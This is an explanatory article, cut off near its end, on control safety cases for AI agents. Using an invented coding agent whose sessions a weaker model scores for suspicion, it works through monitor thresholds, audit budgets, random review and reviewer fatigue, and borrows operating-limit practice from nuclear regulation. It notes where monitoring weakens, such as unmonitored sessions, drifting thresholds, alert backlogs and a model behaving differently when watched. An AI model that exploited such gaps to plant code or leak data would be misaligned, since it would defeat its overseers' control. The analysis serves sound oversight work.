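# Control safety cases and the audit and threshold settings they depend on

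## What a control safety case claims and which settings it relies on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A developer or operator usually writes one before a major decision, such as whether to start up a plant or release a product, and reviewers then look for flaws in it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal start of the practice to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. The aviation, petrochemical, railway and car industries adopted it later. Since 2024, AI companies and government institutes have been adapting it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

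In a control safety case, the developer grants that its model might be misaligned, meaning it might pursue aims nobody intended, and argues that monitoring, review and limits on the model's actions would catch or contain the harm anyway. That argument depends on settings that staff can change during ordinary work: how much of the model's activity is monitored, how suspicious something must look before a person reads it, and how many hours people have for reading.

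### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the top claim and describes an outcome. In the paper's example, the developer claims that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. A claim that the developer ran the usual tests would not be enough, because it describes a process and doesn't show that the system is safe. The reader is supposed to presume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

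Nuclear inspectors use nearly the same vocabulary. ONR's *Safety cases*, the June 2026 guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives the sample claim that reactor fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products in normal operation and anticipated faults. The evidence consists of test results, calculations and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. It needs separate attention because good test results don't by themselves establish that they are sufficient to support the claim.

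The fourth part, scope or context of use, matters most for this subject. Under the definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a system is safe only "for a given application in a given environment". SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which standardizes diagrams of safety arguments, treats context as a separate element from claims and evidence. For AI, Buhl and colleagues want the scope to describe the system and its safeguards in detail, list which changes the case still covers and which require an updated one, and state any other restrictions, such as an expiry date.

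A safety case covers one system, while a frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks across all its most capable models. A developer can comply with its framework without having shown that the framework is any good, so Buhl and colleagues say a safety case should justify the framework as well as report compliance with it. They acknowledge that critics have long complained that safety cases create false assurance. They also note that most practitioners believe safety cases work, though there is little empirical evidence for this.

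### Assuming the worst about the model

Buhl and colleagues, following earlier work by Clymer and others, list four ways to argue that a capable model will not cause a catastrophe. The model may be unable to do serious harm even if it tried (inability), safeguards may stop it (control), it may reliably behave well (trustworthiness), or other AI systems may have verified that it will cause no serious harm (deference). In 2024 they expected the first safety cases to rest on inability, and expected that argument to stop working as models improved. They also warned that nobody had well-established methods for supporting the other three.

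Anthropic published an early statement of the control argument in 2024, in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. It is now mainly of historical interest. The company wrote it about a hypothetical model at a safety level, ASL-4, that it had not yet defined, left the probabilities blank, and added that "Nothing here constitutes a commitment or a plan." The second of the sketches is the one about control, and it starts from a simple decomposition:

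P(misaligned and catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe | misaligned)

In the control approach, the developer bounds the second factor on the right and does not try to show that the first is small, though that would be the intuitive approach. Since the first factor cannot exceed 1, a bound on the second also bounds the product.

In the sketch, a weaker model that the developers trust reads every response and labels it "Safe", "Unsure" or "Likely Malign". An "Unsure" response leads to a refusal but raises no alarm, because too many of those alarms would be false. A "Likely Malign" response goes to a safety team, and if the team agrees with the label, the company halts the deployment and publishes a report. The developers calibrate the monitor so that it very rarely labels harmless responses "Likely Malign", and a person reads a small share of the samples. The developers then test this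 setup against a model they trained to attack it. They conclude that a malign model could not have more than an X% chance of doing consequential harm without also having more than a Y% chance of the monitor flagging its outputs.

X and Y depend on the audit and threshold settings as well as the model, so both can change if the developer moves the line between "Unsure" and "Likely Malign" or changes the share of samples that a person reads. A sketch can use phrases like "very rare" and "a small fraction", but a real case needs the figures. Anthropic wrote that none of its three sketches fully dealt with the risk. *AI Control Safety Cases* (Korbak, 2025) presents a fuller sketch by Korbak and colleagues, in which the estimated bound on risk applies in deployment only if the deployed measures are the ones the developer evaluated.

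### An invented case: the coding agent

An imaginary AI company lets an agent, built on one of its own models, write code for its engineers. This is an internal deployment, which means a developer's use of its own models, released or not, in research, engineering and operations. The agent runs about 10,000 sessions a week, each ending with a proposed change to the company's code. A monitor, here a second, weaker model, reads the record of each session and scores it from 0 to 100 for how suspicious it looks. Sessions that score 70 or more go to human reviewers. The agent's code waits 24 hours before it can reach live systems, and a reviewer can stop it during that time.

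The company claims that if the agent tried to plant harmful code, there would be at least an 85% chance of stopping that code before it went live. For evidence, staff staged 200 harmful sessions and ran them through the monitor together with a large number of ordinary ones. The monitor flagged 180 of the 200, so its detection rate was 90%. It also flagged 1% of the ordinary sessions, which is its false-alarm rate. Reviewers read the 180 flagged sessions and recognised 171 as harmful, always in time to stop the code. That makes 171 out of 200, or 85.5%. (A real case would need a wider margin than half a point, since another 200 sessions would give a slightly different result.)

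Each of the six settings supports a particular step in the reasoning.

| Setting | Value in the tests | Step of the argument that it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the share of sessions that the monitor sees at all | All sessions | A harmful session comes before the monitor |
| Monitor version | Version 3 | The measured detection rate describes the monitor now at work |
| Alert threshold: the score at which a session goes to review | 70 out of 100 | A harmful session scores high enough to reach a reviewer |
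| Reviewer hours | 80 a week | Somebody reads the flagged session carefully enough to recognise the harm |
| Response time | 8 hours from alert to decision | The reviewer stops the code within its 24-hour wait |
| Random-sample rate | 1 in 100 unflagged sessions | The company has a chance to learn that the monitor misses more than the tests suggested |

Reviewer hours determine the audit budget, which is the amount of activity that people or stronger models can review in a given period. At 20 minutes a session, 80 hours a week is enough to review 240 sessions. That covers the roughly 100 false alarms and 100 randomly chosen sessions of an ordinary week, with capacity for about 40 more.

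Coverage, monitor version, threshold, reviewer hours and response time each affect a step in a sequence, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If the detection rate is 90%, the overall chance cannot exceed 90%, even with perfect reviewers. The detection rate depends on both the monitor version and the threshold, so a rate for version 3 is meaningless unless the threshold of 70 is also given.

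Reading a random one in a hundred unflagged sessions would catch a given harmful one about 1% of the time, so the company should not rely on random sampling to catch what the monitor misses. Sampling is more useful for updating the evidence behind the safety case. Buhl and colleagues advise developers to track, after deployment, whether a safeguard performs at the rate the safety case assumed. But if real sabotage is rare, the samples will nearly always contain none, and even a long series of such results is weak evidence about how many harmful sessions the monitor would miss.

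The claim also covers only harm that passes through live code, because the 24-hour wait does not help against other harm. If the agent leaked data during a session, the damage would be done before anyone read the record. The company would need other restrictions to cover leaks, and a separate argument for them.

### The tested and the running configuration

The tested configuration is the model, monitor, threshold, budget, coverage and response arrangements in force when the company gathered its evidence. The running configuration is the same items as they stand in actual use. The two presumably match on the day the company approves the agent. Suppose that three months later one team starts running the agent through a new build tool that sends no records to the monitor, and a tenth of all sessions move there. The monitor, the threshold and the reviewers' hours have not changed, but if harmful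 sessions are as likely there as anywhere else, the chance of stopping harmful code has dropped from 85.5% to about 77%, and the company's claim is false.

This failure is familiar in older industries. ONR tells its inspectors to be wary of a safety case that does not reflect the actual state of the facility, and lists poor control of modifications among the causes. It also warns about the cumulative effect of many modifications, which is easy to miss when each one is approved separately. An appendix to its guide covers the RAF Nimrod that crashed over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 service personnel. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, criticised safety cases that described ageing aircraft as they were originally designed and ignored their deterioration. Operators at RAF Kinloss did not know that the original Nimrod safety case existed, and it was fully accessible from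 only one computer terminal, at BAE Systems. An engineer who raises an alert threshold to clear a backlog may likewise never have seen the safety case that depends on the old value.

AI systems change faster than aircraft do, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that rigorous documentation is hard to maintain at that pace. It says the field lacks ways to handle large volumes of live operational data, methods for updating an argument automatically with little effort, and common standards for both. The coding agent's case seems easier than that list suggests, because a short script could compare most of the six recorded values with the current ones every night. Coverage is harder to check, because the company must first know every place where the agent runs. Somebody also has to work out how any difference affects the 85%.

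### A reported fact and a promised condition

In the safety case, the company could report that the alert threshold was 70 during the tests, which would remain true even if someone later changed the threshold. Or it could promise to keep the threshold between 65 and 70, and to suspend the agent whenever the value falls outside that range. This promise is an operating limit, a stated range for a setting outside which the safety case no longer applies and the company must take a specified action. An operating limit needs change control, a procedure that decides whether a change may go ahead and whether the company must reassess the safety case first. The range has a minimum because a lower threshold sends more sessions to the same reviewers, who may then read each one less carefully or too late. A minimum of 65 would need its own test.

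Both forms appear in the illustration by Buhl and colleagues. Their imaginary developer describes its monitoring in one line, saying roughly that an AI assistant will watch activity and flag suspected violations to a member of staff. It gives no threshold, coverage or staffing level. The same developer sets explicit buffers for growth in the model's capabilities, including one that covers a year of expected gains from better prompting and software around the model, and commits to preparing a new safety case once growth has used them up. The missing monitoring details matter little in this example because the argument relies on the model's inability to cause harm and hardly at all on monitoring. In a control safety case, the same omission would leave the argument's main support without specified settings.

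A written commitment to keep a setting is not enough by itself. When a project proceeds with limits on how people may use a system, the UK Ministry of Defence asks its leaders how users will learn of the limits and how the limits will be enforced. It also asks whether several limits might interact and make the system less safe, as the threshold and the reviewers' hours clearly could. ONR lists safety limits and conditions, operating instructions and training requirements among the outputs of a safety case.

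### The objection from established safety practice

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at York, think that frontier AI safety cases have adopted the name of the practice without much of its method. Buhl and colleagues, like Clymer and his co-authors, recommend safety cases because dangerous industries use them. Part of Feakins and colleagues' argument is that this reason holds only if AI developers also adopt those industries' methods. Otherwise, a safety case is only a file of evidence that a developer presents at release.

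According to Feakins and colleagues, AI safety cases differ from established practice mainly in their timing. Established practice begins the safety case with the first design decisions and continues it until decommissioning, whereas the AI literature mostly uses it to justify releasing a finished model. They draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout development; the absence of crashes in tests is only one part of the argument. They also find faults in how AI safety cases are constructed. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence suffices.

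They propose starting with hazards. The developer lists what could cause harm, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, removes the hazards it can, reduces the rest, and names a person who accepts the remaining risk. A hazard log records each hazard and the action due on it. The safety case then presents the results as an explicit argument covering development, deployment and the period afterwards. Feakins and colleagues draw such an argument for two hazards, deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their argument is an illustration based on existing research, and they leave its further development to later work.

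Some of this criticism is too broad. Buhl and colleagues do call the safety case a living document that the developer should keep updating, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl's paper discusses this, though briefly. A control safety case also partly answers the criticism about training. Its author assumes the worst about the model's aims, so careful choices during training add a margin that the argument does not need. The criticism still applies to the period after release, when the threshold, the coverage and the reviewers' workload can all drift. A hazard log for the coding agent would have listed the sessions that the monitor does not cover and named the person responsible, so the team with the new build tool would have known whom to ask.

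## How the conclusion changes with the threshold and the audit budget

Manufacturers have long had to work out how the result of an inspection depends on its settings. A buyer who cannot inspect every part in a delivery can inspect a random sample and send the delivery back if the sample contains too many defective parts. *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, a page in the online handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, defines such a plan by the size of the sample and the number of defective parts the buyer will tolerate in it. In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, inspectors look at 20 parts from each delivery. If 8% of the parts are defective and the buyer tolerates one defective part in the sample, the chance of rejecting the delivery is a little under 50%. If the buyer tolerates none, the chance is over 80%, but this stricter rule also rejects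 about a third of deliveries in which only 2% of the parts are defective.

The inspectors examine 20 parts under either rule, so the whole difference comes from the number the buyer tolerates. In a control safety case, the alert threshold corresponds roughly to that number, and the audit budget to the sample size.

### Reading a random share of sessions

Suppose that reviewers read a random share r of an AI agent's sessions, and that they recognise a harmful session with probability q when they read one. They catch any given harmful session with probability rq. If there are n harmful sessions, and catching or missing one has no bearing on the others, the chance of catching at least one is

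1 − (1 − rq)^n

The part in brackets is the chance of missing one session, and its nth power is the chance of missing all n. Ausvet's *Important formulae for surveillance*, a reference sheet on detecting animal disease, contains an expression of the same form, in which n is the number of animals tested, the share of infected animals replaces r, and the test's detection rate replaces q.

With an invented q of 80%, the formula gives these results:

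| Share of sessions read | Chance of catching a single harmful session | Chance of catching at least one of 50 | Harmful sessions needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 87% | 74 |
| 0.2% | 0.16% | 8% | 1,871 |

So random review can work well against harm that builds up over many sessions. It is nearly useless if a single session can cause a catastrophe, because n is then 1 and reviewers who read 5% of sessions have a 4% chance of catching it. The 87% in the table does not show that review would prevent a catastrophe, because it counts as a success the case in which reviewers catch only the fiftieth harmful session, after 49 have done their damage. At this rate of review, the first harmful session they catch will on average be the 25th.

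The formula makes more sense for the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the agency chooses its sample sizes by the probability of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects for somebody to have acquired a significant quantity of nuclear material. Finding one defective item is useful if it takes many to make up that quantity. An AI developer who relies on the same formula needs a comparable reason to think that the harm takes many sessions. Leaking a large database in small pieces might qualify, but deleting it would not.

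Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, describe accounting for the stakes by multiplying the chance that a surveillance programme misses an infection by the cost of missing it, then adding the result to the cost of the programme. If the chance of missing a single catastrophic session is 96%, nearly all of the expected cost remains.

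Catching a flaw is worth more if it leads to a wider search. Under one scheme in *Attribute Sampling Plans*, when a sample fails, inspectors must check every remaining item in the delivery and replace the defective ones. Reviewers who find one planted flaw in a company's code could likewise check the agent's earlier sessions and remove any other flaws they find, though this could not undo harm that had already happened.

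The same arithmetic shows how little a clean random sample proves. The North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) warns that sampling can never prove a pest absent. It can only show, with a certain confidence, that infestation is below a certain level. Suppose that reviewers read a random 5,000 of a week's 100,000 sessions and find nothing harmful. If they recognise 80% of the harmful sessions they read, they can conclude with 95% confidence that there were no more than about 75 harmful sessions that week. This is little support for a safety case that requires fewer than five.

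The formula assumes independence, which seems doubtful for an agent that repeats the same kind of attempt. If reviewers either recognise every attempt of that kind or recognise none, the 80% applies once to the whole series. With 50 harmful sessions and a 5% review rate, the chance of a catch is then about 74% instead of 87%, and it cannot exceed 80% however many sessions there are. The chance also depends on how reviewers choose sessions. If they pick one project in 20 at random and read all its sessions, and all 50 harmful sessions belong to the same project, they have only about a 5% chance of seeing any of them. NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling* sets out a separate calculation for pests that occur in clusters, and a developer who samples by team or project would need one as well.

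### Moving the alert threshold

If reviewers can read 1,000 of 100,000 sessions, a random choice will include, on average, only 1% of the harmful ones. A monitor can improve on this by directing reviewers to the most suspicious sessions. Inspectors in animal health do something similar when they concentrate on the animals most likely to have a disease, which Meletis and colleagues call risk-based sampling. The improvement depends on how well the monitor separates harmful from harmless sessions and on where the company sets the threshold. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this kind of problem, treats these two factors separately.

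Take an invented monitor whose scores for harmless sessions average 30, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10. Its scores for harmful sessions average 60, with the same spread. Assume also that both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The averages are then three standard deviations apart, and moving the threshold does not change that distance. If the threshold lies z standard deviations above the harmless average, the two rates are

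false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(z)

detection rate = Φ(3 − z)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average.

To flag 1% of harmless sessions, the company sets the threshold at about 53.3 (z is about 2.33). The monitor then flags about 75% of harmful sessions, while reading the same number of sessions at random would catch only 1% of them. At a threshold of 60.9, the monitor flags only 0.1% of harmless sessions, but it also flags only about 46% of harmful ones, because the threshold is slightly above their average score.

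If the safety case needs a detection rate of 70%, it holds at the first threshold and fails at the second, even though the model and the monitor are the same. Moving to the second threshold could easily look like an improvement to someone trying to reduce reviewers' workload, because it removes nine out of ten false alarms.

The coding agent's monitor caught 90% of staged harmful sessions with 1% false alarms, which would require a separation of about 3.6 standard deviations under the same assumptions. Real scores may not fit those assumptions, especially at high thresholds. At a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, the threshold depends on the highest-scoring harmless session in each thousand, and a bell curve that fits the other 999 may fit that one badly. A company should therefore count the actual detections and false alarms at every threshold it might use. This takes a lot of data,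 because even 10 false alarms among 10,000 harmless sessions are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

Instead of raising the threshold, a company could reduce false alarms by requiring a second person to confirm each finding, but that lowers detection too. USDA APHIS, the US agriculture department's animal and plant health inspectorate, warns that a series of tests with almost no false positives will miss more true cases, and that sample sizes must allow for this. Suppose the monitor flags 75% of harmful sessions, a first reviewer recognises 95% of those, and a second reviewer confirms 90% of the ones the first passes on. The overall detection rate is about 64%, too low for a safety case that needs 70%.

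### When traffic grows and the budget does not

The company cannot choose its threshold freely, because reviewers have to read the alerts. If harmful sessions are rare, nearly every alert is a false alarm. If there are T sessions a week and reviewers can read B alerts in that time, the company can flag at most B/T of the sessions without building up a backlog. That limit sets a minimum for the threshold, and the threshold determines the detection rate.

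Suppose the invented monitor scores 100,000 sessions a week and the reviewers can read 100 alerts a week. The company can then flag 0.1% of sessions, which sets the threshold at 60.9 and gives a detection rate of about 46%. If traffic doubles and the reviewers still read 100 alerts, the company can flag only 0.05% of sessions. The threshold has to rise to about 62.9, and the detection rate falls to about 39%.

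Monitoring can loosen without anyone deciding to loosen it. An engineer may raise the threshold slightly to keep the queue at its usual length. If the software sends reviewers the 100 highest-scoring sessions each week, the effective threshold rises by itself as traffic grows. The reviewers would see no change in their workload.

How much this matters again depends on how many sessions are harmful. With five independent harmful sessions, the chance that the monitor flags at least one falls from about 95% to about 92%, which a company might accept. With a single catastrophic session, the chance of stopping it falls by the full seven percentage points.

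Random review also becomes less effective as traffic grows if the number of reviews stays fixed. Reviews that covered 5% of sessions cover only 2.5% after traffic doubles, and the chance of catching at least one of 50 harmful sessions drops from 87% to about 64%. If the number of harmful sessions doubles along with traffic, the chance is about 87% again, but there are 100 harmful sessions.

### When there are more alerts than people can read

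Lowering the threshold makes the monitor flag more of the harmful sessions, but this stops helping once there are more alerts than the reviewers can read. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions a week and the reviewers can read 1,000 alerts, which they choose at random if there are more. The last column of the table does not account for reviewers' mistakes.

| Share of harmless sessions flagged | Threshold | Alerts a week | Harmful sessions flagged | Alerts read | Harmful sessions flagged and read |
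|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60.9 | 100 | 46% | All | 46% |
| 1% | 53.3 | 1,000 | 75% | All | 75% |
| 2% | 50.5 | 2,000 | 83% | Half | 41% |
| 5% | 46.4 | 5,000 | 91% | A fifth | 18% |

The chance that someone reads a given harmful session is highest, at 75%, when the alerts just fill the reviewers' time. If the company then lowers the threshold to 50.5, the monitor's detection rate rises by eight points, but the chance that someone reads the session falls to 41%. Reporting only the detection rate would make this change look like an improvement.

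The loss depends on the order in which reviewers read the alerts. If they always start with the highest scores, they would read the same 1,000 sessions as before and lose nothing. Reviewers who read alerts in order of arrival would fall steadily behind. If code waits only 24 hours before it goes live, as in the coding agent's case, they would soon reach almost every alert after the code is live.

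Reviewers may also read less carefully when there is more to read. Most research on this effect, called alert fatigue, comes from medicine, where record-keeping software shows clinicians reminders about recommended care and alerts about drug interactions. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. With each additional reminder per patient visit, the likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30%. It also fell by 10% with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones for the same patient.

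Less expectedly, clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. This suggests that a company should worry less about how many sessions a reviewer handles in a week and more about how many alerts each session produces. It could start by merging duplicate alerts. But the study was observational, with no random assignment of alert loads. Acceptance also doesn't measure correct judgment, because clinicians are often right to dismiss an alert. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential earlier review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

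More recent studies have not settled the matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that in a study of British hospitals, nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift described a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. The study was cross-sectional and relied partly on the nurses' own reports, so it cannot show that the alerts were the cause. According to *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), researchers still understand alert fatigue poorly and measure it inconsistently. An AI developer can't use a figure from medicine for how quickly reviewers tire, and would have to measure its own reviewers at their expected workload.

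Reviewers may also miss harmful sessions because they are so rare. If one session in 100,000 is harmful, a monitor that flags 1% of harmless sessions and 75% of harmful ones gives its reviewers about 1,300 false alarms for every harmful session it flags. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that even trained screeners miss rare targets. In earlier laboratory experiments, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs) examined millions of searches and found that people are highly prone to error when items are exceedingly rare. Searching an image differs from reading a session record, so the effect may not be the same size.

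Cox (2026) gives a common explanation in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. When targets are rare, people want stronger evidence before they report one, and they stop looking sooner. In signal detection terms, the reviewers have raised their own threshold, and the monitor's settings don't show that change. The coding agent's reviewers recognised 95% of the flagged sessions in the tests, but all of those sessions were harmful. A fairer test would mix a few staged sessions into an ordinary week's alerts without telling the reviewers which ones were staged.

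### How much a test result supports

A perfect test record does not rule out all risk. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons that after n operations without complications, the true complication rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence and for n above 30. By the same rule, a monitor that misses none of 300 harmful test sessions could still have a miss rate of about 1%. If the rate were exactly 1%, the chance of 300 detections in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make that result even less likely. With one miss in 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

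At 95% confidence, the coding agent's 171 successes out of 200 support a claimed success rate of only about 81%, below the company's 85%.

These bounds apply only at the tested threshold. If staff recorded only that the monitor flagged all 300 sessions at 53.3, they cannot tell how many it would have flagged at 60.9. If they had kept the scores, they could count the detections at any other threshold without a new test. They would still need new evidence about the reviewers, whose workload changes with the threshold.

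The bounds also assume that the test cases are independent. Staff who need 300 harmful sessions may well write 30 scenarios and make ten variants of each. If the monitor catches one variant, it will probably catch the other nine, so these contribute less evidence than nine new scenarios would. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, corrects for this with a number called the design effect:

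D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how alike the cases within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than cases from different groups) to 1 (identical). In Stevenson's example, researchers survey villages of 75 households to find out who still uses a donated cooking stove. With a ρ of 0.20, D is 15.8, so the survey needs nearly 16 times as many households as it would if the households' responses were independent.

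For the 300 test sessions, an invented ρ of 0.2 gives a D of 2.8. The sessions then provide about as much evidence as 107 independent tests, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 1% to roughly 2.8%. If all ten variants of a scenario are effectively the same test, the 300 sessions count as only 30 tests and the bound is about 10%. Readers cannot tell which of these bounds applies if a safety case gives the number of tests but not how staff produced them.

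A different error is to use the worst plausible value for each probability that a control safety case multiplies, which makes the result too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining 3/n bounds in this way compounds the pessimism beyond the stated 5%. Suppose two steps each pass 300 independent tests without a failure. Adding their separate 1% bounds gives a combined failure rate of up to 2%. But if each step failed 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failure in either set of tests would be only about 0.24%. Computing the bound for the whole sequence at once gives about 1%, which the evidence supports.

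Statistical corrections don't help if the staged sessions are easier to spot than real ones would be. Suppose staff wrote fairly obvious sabotage, with scores averaging 60, and real harmful sessions would average 55. At the threshold of 53.3, detection would then be about 57% instead of 75%. More tests of the same kind would make the 75% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 57%. A model may also behave differently when people are watching it, so test results may not describe how it behaves in ordinary use.

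### The range over which the claim holds

Suppose the company claims that reviewers will read and recognise at least 70% of harmful sessions in time to stop them. It has the invented monitor, 100,000 sessions a week and reviewers who can read 1,000 alerts. For now, assume that the monitor sees every session and that reviewers make no mistakes. To detect 70% of harmful sessions, the monitor must flag at least 0.67% of harmless ones. To stay within the audit budget, it can flag at most 1,000 in 100,000, or 1%. So the claim holds if

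0.67% ≤ share flagged ≤ B/T = 1%

The workable threshold is between about 53.3 and 54.8. A higher threshold lets too many harmful sessions through, and a lower one produces more alerts than the reviewers can read. This range is only 1.5 points wide, while the scores of ordinary sessions vary by tens of points.

The range narrows as traffic grows, because its upper limit, B/T, falls while its lower limit stays at 0.67%. The two limits meet at about 150,000 sessions a week, and above that no threshold can make the claim true. The company would then have to hire more reviewers, improve the monitor or accept a weaker claim. If it hires reviewers in proportion to traffic, B/T stays at 1% and the range doesn't change.

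That calculation favored the company. Each row of the next table assumes the same monitor and 1,000 reviews a week, except for the change listed in the first column.

| Assumption | Smallest share of harmless sessions that the monitor must flag | Weekly traffic at which the range closes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact detection rates, perfect reviewers, full coverage | 0.67% | 150,000 sessions |
| Detection rates estimated from 300 independent tests, with 95% confidence | 0.95% | 105,000 sessions |
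| Reviewers recognise 95% of the harmful sessions they read | 0.90% | 111,000 sessions |
| Reviewers recognise 95%, and the monitor sees 95% of sessions | 1.25% of the sessions it sees | 84,000 sessions |

In the last row, two ordinary shortfalls of 5% make the claim false at the current traffic of 100,000 sessions, whatever threshold the company chooses. In the second row the claim holds, but traffic could grow by only about 5% before the claim failed. A company that had tested at one threshold and found 75%, against the required 70%, might have thought it had a comfortable margin.

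A change in the mix of work can also move the range of acceptable thresholds. Suppose engineers start giving the agent unusual but harmless tasks, and the average score of a harmless session rises from 30 to 33. At a threshold of 53.3, the number of alerts roughly doubles to 2,100 a week. The company can bring the number back to 1,000 by raising the threshold to 56.3, but if harmful sessions still average 60, the monitor then detects only about 65% of them. No threshold now satisfies both conditions, although traffic, staffing and the monitor have not changed.

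A company therefore has to recalculate the range when its inputs change, and decide in advance what to do if the current threshold falls outside the new range. Industrial buyers face a similar problem when a supplier's quality changes, and ISO 2859-1, an international sampling standard, gives them rules for switching between normal, tightened and reduced inspection. *Attribute Sampling Plans* warns that buyers and suppliers lose the plans' protection if they do not follow those rules.

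## How a safety case can fix its settings as operating limits

A calculated range for the alert threshold only helps if the engineer who changes the threshold knows the range and has to stay within it. Nuclear operators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They work from a list of limits already derived from the reactor's safety analysis, so they don't have to reread the analysis before each decision. The list also specifies what they must do, and often how quickly, if the plant goes outside a limit.

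### Technical specifications for reactors

American reactor operators call these limits technical specifications. Under 10 CFR 50.36 (*Technical specifications*), a federal regulation dating from 1968, every reactor licence must include them, and they must be derived from the safety analysis the operator submitted. In an example from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch. That figure becomes the limit in the specifications, which the NRC attaches to the operating licence once it has approved them.

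The strictest limits are safety limits, which protect the physical barriers that guard against a release of radioactivity. An operator that exceeds one must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC, investigate the cause and wait for permission to restart. Automatic protection devices must be set to correct a fault before the plant reaches a safety limit. Limiting conditions for operation define the lowest equipment performance at which the plant may run normally. Below that level, the operator must shut the reactor down or take a remedial action that the specifications permit. Surveillance requirements cover the tests, calibrations and inspections that show whether the plant is within its limits.

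*Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, gives an example of the deadlines. A reactor might be allowed to run indefinitely with two or more emergency diesel generators available, but for only seven days with one. With none, the operator would have to shut it down within 12 hours.

The seven days are a compromise, because shutting down a reactor also carries risks. ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*, a guide for British inspectors, describes a plant that normally needs four emergency feed pumps but may run on three for perhaps 24 hours. As a condition, the operator might have to reduce power or check other systems more often.

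The American rule also specifies which items need a limiting condition, including instruments that detect serious deterioration of the coolant system's pressure boundary, values that the accident analysis starts from, and equipment that the analysis relies on to limit an accident. By the same logic, five of the coding agent's six settings would need one: coverage, monitor version, threshold, reviewer hours and response time. The random-sample rate looks more like a surveillance requirement, because it mainly serves to check the evidence.

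### Operating rules in Britain

British nuclear site licences contain 36 standard conditions, listed in the *Licence condition handbook* (2017) from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Condition 23 covers operating limits, which the British call operating rules. ONR's inspection guide *Licence Condition 23*, updated in August 2026, gives the text. The condition requires the operator to produce a safety case that identifies the limits necessary for safety, and to keep its operations within them at all times. ONR can choose some of the rules for its own approval, and the operator may not change those without ONR's agreement.

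A British operator therefore has more freedom to choose the form of its limits, but it must still comply with any it leaves off the list, because ONR says the condition applies to every limit in the safety case, explicit or implicit. If an AI company's claim depended on a threshold of 70, the company could hardly argue under such a regime that it had only reported the threshold and never promised to keep it.

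Under ONR's guidance, an operating rule should state a limit and leave instructions to a separate document. ONR's example of a good rule allows only one container of a certain type in a particular glovebox, which anyone can check by looking. The rule may rest on a complicated calculation about mass, enrichment and configuration, but the operator should not have to repeat it. Rules should cover staffing levels where the safety case relies on people, and should include assumptions such as how often or how long a task is performed. ONR also wants a margin for instrument errors and delays between measurements, so that a plant cannot appear to comply while it is outside its limits.

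Each rule should have a written reason that links it to the safety case. ONR calls this link a "golden thread". With one in place, the engineer who raised a threshold to clear a backlog would have found a note beside the setting explaining which claim depended on it.

Condition 22 covers changes, which ONR's *LC22* defines to include software updates, operators' workarounds, repairs, temporary alterations and the deliberate disabling of interlocks, the devices that prevent unsafe combinations of actions. The operator classifies each change by its safety significance and gives the more significant ones more scrutiny. Inspectors check that nobody has split a large change into small ones to put it in a lower category. They also look for a register of current and planned changes, which is meant to stop two teams from making conflicting changes to the same plant.

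### Sorting changes by their effect on safety

Requiring approval for every change would be slow and not necessarily safer. ONR's *Review of regulation under Licence Condition 23* (2016) found that requiring approval for every change to previously approved rules, however minor, created unnecessary work for both the regulator and the operator.

The American filter is 10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR. An operator may change the plant or its procedures without prior approval only if the change needs no amendment to the technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria. It needs approval if the change would cause more than a minimal increase in:

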